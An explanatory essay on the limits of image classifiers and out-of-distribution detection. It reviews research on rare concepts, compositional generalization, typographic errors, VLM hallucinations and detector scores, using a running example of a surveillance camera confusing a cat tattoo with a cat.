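Even a collection of 400 million images has few examples of many things. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, compared how often a concept occurs in the training data with how well models handle it. They took 4,029 concepts, such as the names of ImageNet classes, from 27 tests and counted the training images in which both the picture and the caption contained the concept. They made the comparison for 34 models, ten of which were versions of CLIP and the rest image generators.

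Accuracy rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the count $n$:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} n.$$

If $b$ were 10 points, going from 100 examples to 1,000 would add 10 points, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 would add another 10. The pattern remained when the training data excluded the 50 million images most similar to the tests, and it also appeared in models trained entirely on generated images.

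Udandarao and colleagues then picked 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake, and collected 130,000 test images of them. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on these images than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points. The gap seemed to shrink as models got larger. Some of it may also have causes other than rarity, because a wormsnake is hard to tell from other small brown snakes however many pictures a model trains on.

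Concepts that were rare in one collection tended to be rare in the others too (the correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.97), so a firm that downloaded a different collection would fill fewer gaps than it might hope. More images from the web would lower the missing mass only slowly.

Cat tattoos are probably not rare online. People photograph a new tattoo to show it off, close up and in good light, and they mention it in the caption. The entrance camera records a woman with a tattoo reaching for a door, seen from above. When a photograph like that reaches the web, its caption is more likely to be about the woman or the building, so the training loss for that image hardly depends on the tattoo.

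### New combinations of familiar parts

A web-trained model may recognize tattoos, cats and overhead camera views separately without having trained on images that combine all three. Two newer studies tested how well models handle such combinations.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, asked whether a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs, and on sketches of cats, can recognise a sketch of a dog. They trained small CLIP models on photographs of every class plus different mixtures of other styles, then tested every model on sketches of the same held-out classes.

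| Added to the photographs | Correct on held-out sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5 |
| Sketches of other classes | 19.2 |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| Four other styles and sketches of other classes | 28.1 |
| Four other styles and sketches of things that are never a possible answer | 36.9 |
| Four other styles, sketches of other classes, and sketches of the held-out classes | 44.3 |

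Adding four other styles, such as clip art and paintings, helped a lot. Adding sketches of other classes didn't help, and may have hurt slightly. Kempf and colleagues suspected that if every sketch in training shows one of a certain set of classes, the model can learn that any sketch belongs to that set, which is wrong for the held-out classes. When they used sketches of things that weren't among the possible answers, accuracy rose by almost nine points, as their explanation predicts. Even the most varied training failed on very rough doodles.

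This shortcut might be harmless at the entrance. A model trained on many dog tattoos and no cat tattoos might label someone with a cat tattoo "a person with a dog tattoo", but the firm would still count a person.

Kempf and colleagues also partly disagree with Fang and colleagues about the role of language. Ordinary classifiers became more robust too when trained on more styles, but CLIP models trained on the same mixtures were consistently better. Captions may therefore help, although the variety of images matters more in both studies.

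Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, used simpler images to separate the amount of data from its variety. Each image has two attributes, such as a shape and a colour, with $n$ possible values each. In training, each value appears with only $k$ values of the other attribute, so the network trains on $nk$ of the $n^2$ combinations and is tested on the rest. With $n = 3$ and $k = 2$, a ResNet-50 was almost perfect on the six combinations it trained on, but its accuracy at naming coloured digits fell by about 78% on the other three.

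More images of the same combinations barely helped. With $k = 1$, accuracy on new combinations was still 60–80% lower than on familiar ones, even with four times as many training images. When $k = 1$, every 3 might be red and every red digit a 3, so nothing in the data separates the digit from its colour, however many red 3s are added.

More combinations did help. When the network had trained on over three-quarters of them, it got more than 90% of the new ones right on most of the datasets. Uselis and colleagues found that its features had then become nearly additive, meaning that the features of a combination are roughly the sum of one part for each attribute. For the firm's missing cat on skin, additive features would give

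$$u(\text{cat, skin}) = u(\text{cat, shirt}) + u(\text{dog, skin}) - u(\text{dog, shirt}),$$

because the parts for "shirt" and "dog" cancel. The network could then work out what a cat on skin should look like from three combinations that it has. They prove that if features are perfectly additive, and no value's part can be built from the others, training on two combinations per value is enough to get all the rest right.

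Web-trained models only partly avoid the mistake. When Uselis and colleagues estimated the parts from two combinations per value, either CLIP or DINOv2 (a model trained on images without captions) exceeded 90% on some attributes in every dataset. CLIP was better with colours and DINOv2 with shapes. No model exceeded 90% on every attribute, but all of them improved when a small classifier on top of them was trained on more combinations. The test pictures were tidy and had two attributes, so a tattoo on a moving arm is surely harder.

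### When writing overrides the object

Captions also teach a model to read, since the words in a picture often appear in its caption. Radford and colleagues list reading text in images among the skills CLIP learned without anyone intending it to. But Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that a written label on an object could make CLIP misidentify it. It mistook an apple for an iPod when the apple had a piece of paper labeled "iPod" stuck to it.

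An older classifier trained on four labels would be unlikely to make this mistake, because reading text in its training images didn't help it choose the right label. At the entrance, a builder might wear a cap with the logo of Caterpillar, the maker of diggers, which is the word "CAT" in large letters. Training on web images may therefore have made errors caused by the cat tattoo less likely, but errors caused by the cap more likely.

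### Objects that aren't there

Many newer systems are vision-language models, which combine an image network, often CLIP or a similar one, with a language model that answers questions. The firm could ask such a model, "Can you see a cat in this image?"

In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) searched for real images that make vision-language models report objects that aren't there. For each of 380 kinds of object, their software generates images adjusted so that the model reports the object but a separate object detector does not. It then finds similar real images in a collection of about five billion and keeps those on which the two models disagree in the same way. To check that the mistake isn't a one-off, it looks for more images like the ones it kept. A second version starts from written descriptions instead of generated images.

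For three models, the search found over 950,000 images, in more than 19,000 groups, where the model seemed to detect an object that wasn't there. PaliGemma detected a leopard in pictures of beads, and another model detected a dam in cartoons of frogs. People checked a sample of the images found for PaliGemma and saw the object in about 5%, with another 8% unclear, so most of the mistakes are genuine.

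The images also fooled other models, at average rates of 60% for one model built on CLIP, 18% for the large version of Qwen2-VL and 11% for Llama 3.2-VL. Augustin and colleagues then made a harder test from images that had fooled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL. GPT-4o-mini, the best of the four further models in their main comparison, wrongly reported the object in 23% of the images without it. PaliGemma's successor did so in 59%. On an older test of the same kind, such models were wrong only about 4% of the time. Further training on images from the search raised PaliGemma's overall accuracy on the new test from 56.4% to 68.0%, but slightly reduced its performance on other tasks.

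These figures don't measure how often the models make mistakes in ordinary use, because the software searched billions of images for ones that cause mistakes. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do much better. The method would probably miss the tattoo, because its object detector is set to flag the slightest sign of an object. The detector would likely report a cat on the woman's arm, and the software would discard the picture as one that really contains a cat.

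### Odd objects in the street

An open-vocabulary detector takes its labels as text. The firm could use one to find people first, without annotating any images itself, as long as the detector didn't miss anybody.

Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, tested how often open-vocabulary detectors miss strange objects. They took 179 street photographs, each with one annotated object on the road, and had an image generator replace that object with one made from a mixture of up to four random nouns. This produced 3,539 usable pictures. The table shows the percentage of objects that each of four detectors missed when asked to find an "object on the street" or an "obstacle on the street".

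| Detector | "Object", real | "Object", generated | "Obstacle", real | "Obstacle", generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDETR | 10 | 31 | 42 | 40 |
| OmDet | 30 | 26 | 14 | 36 |
| Grounding DINO | 9 | 26 | 34 | 38 |
| YOLO-World | 26 | 49 | 95 | 99 |

Faster R-CNN, which has a fixed list of labels, missed 79% of the real objects and 38% of the generated ones. The open-vocabulary detectors mostly did better on the real objects, but changing a single word in the prompt could change their results a lot. They also drew many boxes away from the annotated objects. Grounding DINO drew over 2,000 such boxes on the 179 real photographs when asked for an "object on the street", though some may have been around things that nobody had annotated.

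The object's location mattered more than its type. The same few scenes caused most of the misses, whatever object the generator put in them. A firm that relies on such a detector should therefore worry less about tattoos than about the part of the picture where the detector tends to overlook people. The firm can find that part by having somebody walk around in front of the camera.

### Trying it at the entrance

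None of the experiments described here used surveillance pictures of tattooed people, so they don't show whether a web-trained model would call the woman a cat. A good one could probably tell a tattoo from a cat in a clear picture if the firm gave it a text description that fits. It could still make the same mistake if given a blurred crop of a forearm and a list of four labels.

Finding out takes the firm less work than before, because it doesn't have to train anything first. It could film 200 volunteers with their animal tattoos visible and then covered, and try different label texts on the pictures. Since the wording of the labels matters so much, it should choose the texts using half of the volunteers and measure the errors on the other half. If the model made no mistakes on the second half, the firm could be 95% confident that the model gets fewer than about 3% of such people wrong,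 provided that the volunteers resemble the tattooed people who normally come in.

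## Can the classifier be made to say that it does not know?

The simplest way to let a classifier abstain is to leave the network unchanged and modify the software around it. The software computes a score $s(x)$ for each image $x$, returns the network's label if the score is at least a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise abstains. Researchers call this selective classification. If the score is the network's confidence and the threshold is 0.9, the security firm's system labels the ordinary pedestrian from the earlier example (0.99) and abstains on the tattooed arm (0.86).

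An OOD detector also consists of a score and a threshold, but it is meant to flag inputs that look unlike the training data, whether or not the classifier labels them correctly. The firm mostly cares about wrong labels, so it needs someone to check an ordinary picture of a dog labeled "cat", but not an unusual picture of a tattooed woman correctly labeled "person".

*Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2021) lists several reasons why an input may be beyond a classifier's competence. Its features may fit two labels equally well, annotators may have labelled similar inputs inconsistently, there may have been few training examples like it, or its class may have been missing from the training set. Low confidence is a natural sign that two labels fit equally well. The tattoo is an example of an input with few similar training examples. A single score won't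 necessarily detect all of these problems well.

### Measuring a detector

The usual measure of a detector is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of ordinary images that the detector accepts against the share of OOD images that it accepts, as the threshold varies. The area equals the chance that a random ordinary image has a higher score than a random OOD image. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that guesses at random.

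For example, suppose three ordinary images have scores of 6.0, 5.5 and 4.8, and two OOD images have scores of 5.1 and −4.9. There are six ways to pair an ordinary image with an OOD image, and the ordinary image has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

A detector can have a good AUROC and still perform poorly at the threshold a firm would use. Many researchers therefore also set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary images pass, and measure the share of OOD images that also pass. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this for 14 networks trained on ImageNet in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. With scores computed from the logits, more than 60% of the OOD images passed on average.

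An average over classes can also mislead. *GHOST* reports that how well unknown inputs are rejected can vary greatly from one known class to another, so a detector might work well on the firm's "vehicle" answers and badly on its "cat" answers.

### Four scores

The oldest common score is the confidence, $s(x) = \max_k p_k$. As the softmax example showed, it does not depend on the overall level of the logits.

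The energy score keeps that level. It is the logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by:

$$s(x) = \ln \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

(Energy usually has the opposite sign, but here a higher score means a more familiar image.) The table gives both scores for the three sets of logits used earlier and for a more detailed tattoo whose "cat" logit is 7 instead of 5.

| Image | Logits (person, cat, dog, vehicle) | Confidence | Energy score |
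|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pedestrian | 6, 1, 0, 0 | 0.99 | 6.0 |
| Tattooed arm | 3, 5, 1, 0 | 0.86 | 5.1 |
| Tattooed arm, each logit lowered by 10 | −7, −5, −9, −10 | 0.86 | −4.9 |
| Arm with a more detailed tattoo | 3, 7, 1, 0 | 0.98 | 7.0 |

Unlike the confidence, the energy score identifies the third row, where the evidence for every label is weak. But it barely differs between the tattooed arm and the pedestrian, and by this score the detailed tattoo is more familiar than the pedestrian. Any threshold that caught the detailed tattoo would also send ordinary pedestrians to a reviewer.

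Other scores use the features from which the network computes its logits. Write $h(x)$ for the list of features of image $x$, and $\mu_c$ for the average list over training images with label $c$. The Mahalanobis score is

$$s(x) = -\min_c\, (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h(x)-\mu_c),$$

where the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the features vary within a class, and together with which others. The score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class average, with each direction rescaled by its usual variation. If one feature has a standard deviation of 2 and another of 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated, a departure of 1 adds only 0.25 to the squared distance in the first and 4 in the second. So an image can differ a lot from the training data in a feature that always varies a lot, and the score will barely fall.

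The nearest-neighbour score avoids describing each class by an average. It is

$$s(x) = -\lVert h(x) - h_{(k)} \rVert,$$

where $h_{(k)}$ is the feature list of the $k$-th closest training image. With $k = 50$, for instance, an image scores well if at least 50 training images have similar features.

There are dozens of other scores, and none is best in every case. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared many of them across several kinds of network and training. Simple scores based on the probabilities were best at finding misclassified images. For OOD images, the best scores depended on the network and on how far the images were from the training data. The researchers could predict a good shortlist of scores for a new network from the geometry of its features on training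 images, so a developer doesn't need example OOD images to make the shortlist.

Most of these scores use only the end of the network, where ink and fur may already produce similar activity. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, instead compare the activity in several layers with what is typical of the predicted class. They report better results than earlier methods on two networks. This might help with a tattoo if the early layers respond differently to ink and fur.

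### Training on outliers

A network could also learn to be unsure. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2018 to add a second set of images, called outliers, which belong to none of the labels. On these, training rewards the network for giving all $K$ labels the same probability. This is outlier exposure, and the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[-\ln p(y \mid x)\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim O}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \ln p(k \mid x')\right],$$

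where $O$ is the source of the outliers and $\alpha$ sets how much they count. With four labels, the second average is lowest, at 1.39, when each label gets 0.25. The probabilities for the tattooed arm would give 2.90, so training on such an outlier would flatten them.

Hein and colleagues' extra training on noise worked in a similar way, and it left their digit network fairly confident about handwritten letters. Li and colleagues found the same kind of limit when they trained two ResNet-18s on the photographs in CIFAR-10 and gave one of them photographs of other things as outliers. The outliers improved detection on most of their tests with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like photographs.

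But the network trained with outliers was more than 10% less accurate on images of the ten known classes that merely looked different from the training set. This matters for the entrance because a tattooed woman belongs to a known class, "person", but looks different from the training images. Using pictures of tattooed people as outliers would teach the network to be unsure about them. If the firm has such pictures, it should label them "person" instead.

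Another option is to add a fifth label, "anything else", with its own training images. Li and colleagues tried this on a small scale, training a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it did badly with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. A fifth label would probably help the firm with foxes and plastic bags if it collected pictures of them for training.

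### Limiting the space given to known labels

Both methods depend on which outliers the developer picks. A more ambitious aim is for the classifier to assign each known label only to inputs close to that label's training examples, and to treat everything else as unknown by default.

Research on open-set recognition, the task of classifying known classes while rejecting unknown ones, has a formal version of this aim. Call the region far from every training example open space. The open-space risk of a label is the share of its territory that lies there:

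$$R_O = \frac{\text{volume of open space that receives the label}}{\text{total volume that receives the label}}.$$

Suppose a classifier uses a single feature, all the training cats lie between 4 and 6 on it, and everything outside that interval counts as open space. A rule that answers "cat" for any value between 3 and 7 has an open-space risk of 0.5, because half of that range is open space. A rule that answers "cat" for any value above 3 has a risk of practically 1, because its range has no upper limit.

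Ordinary networks follow rules of the second kind, which is why Hein and colleagues could raise confidence as high as they liked by moving far enough from the data. According to *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), a threshold on the softmax probability helps somewhat, but it doesn't meet the formal definition of open-set recognition because an image arbitrarily far from the training data can still pass.

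A developer could attack the problem during training by making territory expensive. Let $V(f)$ be the proportion of all possible inputs that classifier $f$ gives a known label rather than "unknown". Training would then minimise

$$\text{loss}(f) + \lambda_1\,\text{complexity}(f) + \lambda_2\, g(V(f)),$$

where $g$ turns the proportion into a penalty of a useful size. The complexity term stops the classifier from wrapping a contorted little region around each training image. As more varied cats arrive, misclassifying them costs more than the extra territory does, and the region for "cat" grows.

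$V(f)$, the amount of input space that the classifier $f$ assigns to known labels, can be hard to compute. For a decision tree, you can find it by counting. If the input is one grey pixel with values from 0 to 255, a tree that answers "unknown" below 128 and "dog" otherwise assigns half of the space to a known label. There is no formula like this for a network, and testing it on random images tells you little because nearly all of them look like static.

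A possible way around this is to first compress each image to a short list of numbers and measure the volume in the compressed space. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume lies close to its surface, so it would be enough to search along each direction for the point where a known label begins. But the number of points to check grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. No one seems to have tested the proposal properly in experiments.

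Even if a volume penalty worked, it would mainly remove confident answers about strange inputs, such as static or a plastic bag in the wind. The region for "cat" must still include tabbies, Persians and cats seen from above in the rain. If the network gives a detailed cat tattoo nearly the same features as a real cat, any region large enough for real cats will also include the tattoo.

### Missing features and new ones

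In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that logit-based detectors succeed by responding to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A fox has some of a dog's features but lacks others, so its logits are lower than a dog's and its energy score falls. The novelty of its bushy tail does not affect the score, because the network never needed a feature for it.

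If they are right, a picture of something strange next to something familiar should usually pass, because none of the familiar features is missing. The tattoo is an extreme case because it adds the features of one known class to a picture that already has features of another, and a better portrait of the cat should make the picture pass more easily.

Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, calls a closely related problem the "familiarity trap", in which a network confidently mistakes new categories for similar known ones. For example, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had not been trained to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

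Li and colleagues tested whether a network's features contain enough information for a better score to separate ordinary images from OOD ones. They trained a simple classifier on the features of both kinds of image, which no real detector could do because it requires examples of the unknown. The classifier's AUROC is a rough ceiling for every detector that uses those features. Even with the largest network they tested, a version of DINOv2 trained on a huge number of web images, the ceiling on a difficult test was more than five points below perfect.

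Actual detectors performed well below the ceiling, largely because most features are irrelevant to any particular kind of OOD image and only add noise. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than ten points on average. But Li and colleagues had to use the OOD images to find those directions, and the best choice for one set of images made detection worse on others. So a firm with enough pictures of tattoos could tune a detector to find them, but the detector might then be worse at finding foxes.

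### Red ink and black ink

Dermatologists often draw on the skin around a lesion before photographing it, and the ink can confuse a classifier. These marks are about the closest this research has come to tattoos. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) used such photographs to find out why detectors catch some marks and miss others.

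Researchers trained networks to label skin lesions malignant or benign, using 25,266 photographs without ink, rulers or colour charts. They then used 40 detection methods to separate another 6,316 photographs without these items from 2,358 with ink and 8,964 with colour charts. They sorted the marks by hand into those with colours similar to a lesion's, such as red, and those with other colours, such as black, green and purple. The results are averages over 25 trained networks.

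Most methods were worse at detecting marks that looked less like a lesion. For example, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. Across the tests on real skin photographs, methods based on features lost an average of 7.1 points when the colour was unlike a lesion, while methods based on the network's output lost 1.5. Only one of the 40 methods, which used an image generator to reconstruct each picture, showed no loss in any of the skin tests.

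Photographs with red marks might differ from the others in some other way, so the team also recoloured the charts and changed nothing else. Most methods still did worse on the unlike colours. In another test, the team added small squares to chest X-rays given to a network trained to detect enlarged hearts. Hearts are bright in an X-ray, and bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. When the team darkened the hearts in the training images and retrained the network, dark squares became easier to detect than bright ones. The features the network had learned to use evidently affected what the detector could find.

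The study's name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counting passes by a team in white often failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walk past. People are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are paying attention to.

Anthony and colleagues trace part of the effect to the rescaling in scores such as Mahalanobis. The features that responded to the colour of the ink tended to vary a lot among ordinary photographs, and these scores give less weight to such features. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap between like and unlike colours for several methods. Varying the colours of the training images was less reliable, helping some methods and hurting others, and strong variation lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

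The missed marks weren't harmless. Accuracy on the lesions fell by nine points with black ink and 20 with purple.

The red ink result is compatible with the familiarity hypothesis if a detector can only respond to things that affect the network's features, even though a mark in a familiar colour would seem more likely to pass. Red ink may strongly activate features meant for lesions, in an unusual combination, whereas black ink may mostly change features that count for little in the score. Most tattoos are dark, so at the entrance a detector that caught every brightly coloured test picture could still miss them. The study didn't vary the shape of the marks, though, and a drawn cat differs from a surgeon's pen line mainly in its shape.

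### Catching confident errors

The firm can accept undetected tattoos as long as the label is right, so a score that finds wrong labels would be enough. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) presents one, called CANARY, for finding errors that the classifier makes with high confidence.

They start from the fact that confidence is a single number computed from hundreds of features, 768 in one of their networks. To a first approximation, a small change to the features alters the confidence only if it has some component along one particular direction. An error might show up in the other 767 directions, where changes leave the confidence as it was.

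CANARY looks for it in four steps:

1. Find the 512 directions in which the features of correctly labelled training images vary most, and subtract the part of the new image's features that lies along them. Write $V$ for the matrix of those directions and $\mu$ for the average features. The remainder is $r(x) = (I - VV^\top)(h(x) - \mu)$.
2. Measure the distance from $r(x)$ to its 100th nearest neighbour among the remainders of training images with the predicted label. An image labelled "cat" is therefore compared only with cats.
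3. Convert this distance to a value $s_r$, the share of correctly labelled validation images that were further from their neighbours. Convert the confidence to a value $s_m$ in the same way, so that a low value is suspicious in both cases.
4. Combine the two as $S = w \ln s_m + (1-w) \ln s_r$, with the weight $w$ chosen on ordinary images.

Suppose 10% of correctly classified images have a confidence as low as the tattooed arm's, and 2% have a remainder as unusual. With $w = 0.8$, the arm's combined score is $0.8 \ln 0.10 + 0.2 \ln 0.02$, or −2.62. An image with the same confidence and an average remainder ($s_r = 0.5$) scores −1.98, so the software would send the tattooed arm's image to a reviewer first.

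Shin and Kim tested CANARY on five networks, each with 77 sets of distorted or unusual photographs, including ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. It ranked errors at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of the 385 cases and was only slightly worse in the other three. It was the best of 20 methods in 308 cases. The table gives the average AUROC for separating correct labels from wrong ones on three of the networks.

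| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

CANARY is reliable, but its advantage over plain confidence is less than one point on each of these networks. The advantage was larger where confidence worked less well. The scores designed for OOD detection did much worse at this task, and on one network the Mahalanobis score was worse than chance.

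Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY can't detect an input that is typical of the wrong class, because its remainder is ordinary. Many of the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A did have somewhat unusual remainders. A cat tattoo might too, if the missing fur or the surrounding skin affects features that hardly vary among real cats, but nobody seems to have checked.

### What do detectors react to?

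Benchmarks for OOD detection often take the unknown classes from a different source than the known ones, so a detector can do well by recognising the source. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) tried to remove this advantage in *ImageNet-OOD*. They chose 31,807 photographs of 637 classes that ImageNet's usual thousand labels don't cover, all from the same larger collection as the known classes. They also spent about 26 hours removing ambiguous cases, such as violas, which look just like violins.

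On an older benchmark, the best newer score beat confidence by 5.5 AUROC points, averaged over 13 networks. On ImageNet-OOD, no score beat it by even one point. In every comparison, confidence was the best score for separating correctly labelled photographs from everything else.

Yang and colleagues found that the newer scores responded more strongly to a changed appearance than to a new class. In one example, they enlarged a photograph of an ostrich, which the network still labelled "ostrich" with a confidence of 0.98. The photograph's energy score had been higher than those of more than 99% of the unknown objects, but after the enlargement it was higher than only 84%. When they mixed ImageNet-R's renditions of known classes with photographs of unknown classes, the renditions tended to rank as less familiar than the photographs on every score they tested.

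That might help the firm, since drawing a cat changes its appearance. A detector that is too sensitive to drawings could catch some tattoos by accident. It would also flag images affected by fog, a dirty lens or the first snow of the year, which the classifier might still label correctly.

Li and colleagues make a more basic objection, that these scores don't measure whether an image came from a different source than the training data. A score based on logits measures whether the network is unsure which known label to choose, and a score based on features measures whether the features are unusual. Such scores can therefore flag familiar kinds of images and miss unfamiliar ones. Networks are unsure about ordinary ImageNet photographs that contain several objects, and logit scores could barely tell these photographs from unknown classes (an AUROC of about 0.6). Logit scores also did no better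 than chance at detecting pictures of striped textures, which ImageNet networks label with their usual confidence.

They argue that the popular remedies don't change this. One is to train several networks, or estimate a range of plausible weights for one network, and flag images on which the versions disagree. But as the developer collects more ordinary data, the versions agree more closely, even on unfamiliar images. In a small experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection of unfamiliar images got worse as the training set grew.

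Another remedy is to model the probability $p(x)$ of each image under the training distribution and flag improbable ones. By Bayes' theorem, however, the chance that an image is OOD is

$$\Pr(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, o(x)}{\pi\, o(x) + (1-\pi)\, p(x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of OOD images and $o(x)$ is how probable $x$ is among them. Even a perfect model of $p(x)$ leaves $o(x)$ unknown. A man dressed as a banana and a close-up of a tattoo may be equally improbable in the training data, but only one of them is common outside a tattoo studio.

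So every detector relies on some assumption about what the unfamiliar images are like. Theorists have studied which assumptions are enough. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024; not the Fang who studied CLIP) gives a condition that any learnable detection problem must meet, and proves that in several settings no method can learn to detect OOD inputs reliably. One obstacle is that the unfamiliar process may sometimes produce the same images as the training distribution, and no detector can tell which of the two such an image came from, however much data it has.

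Fang also points out that the conditions behind these impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and works out when detection is learnable in some more realistic settings. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several negative results become positive if the number of examples needed may depend on the problem, rather than one number having to suffice for all problems. This is a gain in theory, but it doesn't give a firm a way to check whether it has collected enough examples for its own entrance.

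### Most unknown objects are harmless

Even a detector that measured the right thing could raise more false alarms than reviewers can check. If ten of the 2 million people that the firm's thousand cameras record each day have cat tattoos, a threshold that lets 95% of ordinary images through would still flag about 100,000 ordinary images a day. That is about 10,000 for every tattoo, even if the detector catches all ten.

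Most unknown objects that a surveillance system detects are harmless, such as birds or a lost screwdriver, and flagging them all produces too many unwanted alerts. *Relevance Detection of Unknown Classes through Cluster Distances* (Sitaldin, 2022), a thesis at Delft University of Technology, addresses this problem by ranking unknown objects according to their relevance to the user.

The system computes each image's features with a network such as CLIP, and a detector separates known classes from unknown ones. The system then groups the unknown images into clusters with similar features and measures how far each cluster is from the classes that the user has marked as relevant. A cluster close to a relevant class counts as relevant. In the experiments, the relevant classes were road vehicles. The system had to recognise unfamiliar vehicles as relevant and birds as irrelevant, and did so almost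 perfectly, with AUC scores between 0.99 and 1.00.

Vehicles and birds look very different, so this was a fairly easy test. The method also assumes that an unknown object worth an alert will resemble something the user already cares about. If the firm marks people as relevant and animals as irrelevant, the method would probably classify a man in a horse mask as relevant, at least from a distance. But the features of the close view of the tattooed arm could be nearer to those of the cats than to those of the people, and the software would then discard it even after the detector had caught it.

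An easier way to reduce the reviewers' workload is to apply the detector only where a mistake would matter. In the earlier example, the classifier labeled 2,000 pictures a day "cat", ten of them because of a tattoo. If the detector flags four of those ten and 5% of the other 1,990, reviewers look at about 104 pictures a day, and one in 26 has a tattoo. Without the detector, they would look at 200 "cat" pictures for each tattoo they found. The detector would probably miss the six most lifelike tattoos.
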